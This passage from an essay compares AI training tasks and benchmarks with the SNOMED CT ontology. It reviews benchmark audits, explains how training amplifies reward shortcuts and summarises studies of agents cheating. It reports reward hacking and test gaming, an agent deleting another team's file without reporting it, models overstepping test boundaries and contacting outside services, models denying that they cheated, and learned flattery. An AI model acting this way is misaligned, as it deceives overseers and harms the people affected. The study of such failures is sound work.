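| SNOMED CT | Users in member countries and other licence holders | Users, often through a national agency | SNOMED International's editors, who publish release notes |
| Public benchmark | Anyone | Anyone, including by publishing an audit | Its maintainers |
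| Private benchmark | The organisation that runs it | Outsiders can question the method but not a particular task | The organisation that runs it |
| Private training task | The developer and its suppliers | Their staff and contractors | The developer or supplier |

An ontology such as SNOMED CT works just as well however many people read it, but a published test becomes less informative once models have trained on its answers. The security company Gray Swan therefore keeps its test items private and publishes its results and methods instead, as its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains. This protects the test, but outsiders have to trust that each item is fair.

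Developers have good reason to correct some private training tasks, because a faulty test that rejects working code makes their own model worse. They have less reason to correct a task that rewards an agent for something their customers like but other people don't. For example, a landlord might be delighted with an agent that wins every dispute over a deposit, but the tenants couldn't find out how the developer had scored it, let alone object. In SNOMED CT, by contrast, a group of eye specialists could get the editors to replace a misleading name for a kind of glaucoma.

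Developers could publish tasks they no longer use, with a history of corrections, and let independent auditors examine the current ones in confidence. Auditors would then see mistakes before the tasks became public, though developers would have to choose auditors willing to report embarrassing mistakes.

### What audits of public tests found

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for testing agents fairly. It reports that faulty tasks or scoring could overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An agent that completed 20% of its tasks could therefore appear to have completed 40%.

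One of their examples is τ-bench, a test of customer service agents that counted empty responses as successes. When the right answer is to refuse a customer's request, the program checks that the booking database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

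Coding benchmarks have had the most thorough audits. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. An agent receives a bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it hasn't seen. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, so it should have been fairly reliable.

OpenAI later examined 138 of the problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set of 500, because OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble with, but the 82 alone make up 16% of the set.

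An agent that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best published result was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. Models had also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

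OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

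The audits found several kinds of fault, some of which make agents look worse than they are and some better.

| Fault | Example or explanation | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test is too strict | It requires a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions | Too low |
| The description is incomplete | The tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions one | Too low |
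| The test checks too little | An incomplete repair passes | Too high |
| The description is misleading | It points the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject | Too low |

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must then have passed at least a third of the broken ones too, through weak tests, good guesses or knowledge of the answers.

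OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but other people can check its examples because the problems are public. Nobody outside a developer can check the tasks in its private training environments, and many of those tasks may have been written in a hurry.

### Why training makes a flaw worse

SNOMED CT is useful despite its many mistakes. The main argument against treating task specifications like an ontology is that training can turn a rare mistake in them into something an agent does regularly.

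A wrong is-a relation does harm only when someone runs a search that includes it. Of the wrong relations tested on American hospital records, a third had no measurable effect. Running more searches doesn't spread the error or make it worse.

A reward signal works differently. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's attempts at a task uses a shortcut that fools the scoring program. The shortcut scores better than honest work, so each round of training raises its odds by, say, 10%. After n rounds, the odds of the model using the shortcut are:

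odds = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 1.1ⁿ

The model uses the shortcut in about half of its attempts after 97 rounds and in 98% of them after 140. No one has to look for the flaw for this to happen, because the training program reinforces whatever scores well.

The 10% is invented, and in practice it would depend on how much better the shortcut scored than honest work. If honest attempts already got full marks, the shortcut would have no advantage. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that are very hard or broken. If a test rejects correct repairs, honest work earns no reward, and training can reinforce only lucky guesses and cheating. Faults that make scores too low can thus do as much damage in training as faults that make them too high.

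Training also can't reinforce a shortcut the model never tries, but more capable models can think of more shortcuts and get more chances to try them. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes AI developers as intensely focused on increasing the computing power for this kind of training.

*Feeding the machine* points out that models trained on people's preferences can learn a simple shortcut, telling users they've made an excellent point, which is easier than checking facts. Dataconomy reports that Ross Taylor, who used to lead AI research at Meta, has warned that agents find such loopholes in training environments too. Doctors paid by targets also had reasons to look for loopholes, but a medical practice can't try as many variations as an agent in training, or try them as quickly.

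### How often agents cheat now

Gray Swan published its first results on cheating in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan's test puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A program that measured only free space would have given the agent full marks.

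OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day would cheat on about eight of them if that rate applied to a company's ordinary work. Ordinary tasks may prompt cheating less often than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the true number could be much smaller.

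A few months earlier, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had studied models cheating on cybersecurity tests without anyone telling them to. In each task, a model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The institute counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the permitted area or did something prohibited, such as attacking the testing software.

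All five models tried to cheat. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Another AI model read the records to find these cases and may have missed some, so the institute treats the rates as minimums. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked.

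In one case, the institute had set up a task's environment incorrectly, so the model couldn't complete the task properly. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage, but it supports the worry that a faulty specification can lead an agent to do something much worse than fail.

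These studies measured how finished models behave, so they don't directly show that training found flaws in a reward. The models might have learned to cheat during training, or they might just pursue a goal too stubbornly. UK AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal, and the wide range in Gray Swan's results fits that view. Training doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats in most of its runs. But going by the published rates, every model in both studies cheated at least some of the time, so developers can't assume that an agent will ignore the gaps in a specification.

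### Repairs, hidden checks and narrower tasks

Developers can keep correcting mistakes, as the curators did. Training may help them, because a shortcut becomes easier to notice as more attempts use it. A developer can look for sudden jumps in the score and read the attempts that scored highest. Agents can also do some of the auditing, as they did for SWE-Bench Pro.

Developers have to fix a task's reward earlier than editors have to fix an ontology, though. When SNOMED CT's editors add a missing relation, the next search that uses the new release finds the right patients. Correcting a reward doesn't change a model that has already learned the shortcut. The developer has to train the shortcut out of the model or go back to an earlier version, and customers may already be using the faulty model.

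Hidden checks offer some protection. If a model keeps improving on the training score but not on a separate hidden test, it has probably learned a shortcut. But the answers have to stay hidden too. The tests in SWE-bench Verified were hidden from agents, but some of the repairs were in models' training data. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a related problem in the same benchmark, where agents get information they would not have in a realistic setting. A hidden test also becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model, because the chosen version may just be good at that test.

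A human reviewer can recognise a bad result that nobody thought to prohibit, such as deleting another team's file. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST reported, and UK AISI checks its published results by hand. But reviewers can read only a small sample of what agents do. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of a million runs, a reviewer who reads 500 of them should find about four of the 8,000 cases. That is enough to discover that the agent cheats, but not to prevent the damage. Questioning the model or reading its reasoning wouldn't save reviewers much time, because UK AISI found that neither method revealed all the cheating.

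Developers could also write specifications only for narrow work that recurs. If a thorough audit of a rule for paying invoices costs $1,000 and an agent uses the rule 100,000 times, the audit costs one cent per invoice. For a request that nobody will repeat, the audit could easily cost more than the work. Repeated use also gives people more chances to notice errors in the rule, as it does with SNOMED CT.

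Even narrow tasks can be specified incorrectly. The coding problems were narrow, and many of their tests were still wrong. But programmers had written those tests to check particular changes to their own software, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tests for AI models. This should help with routine work, where the same few results are acceptable each time. For a request like Ana's, it will usually take less work to let her look at the flights and choose one.
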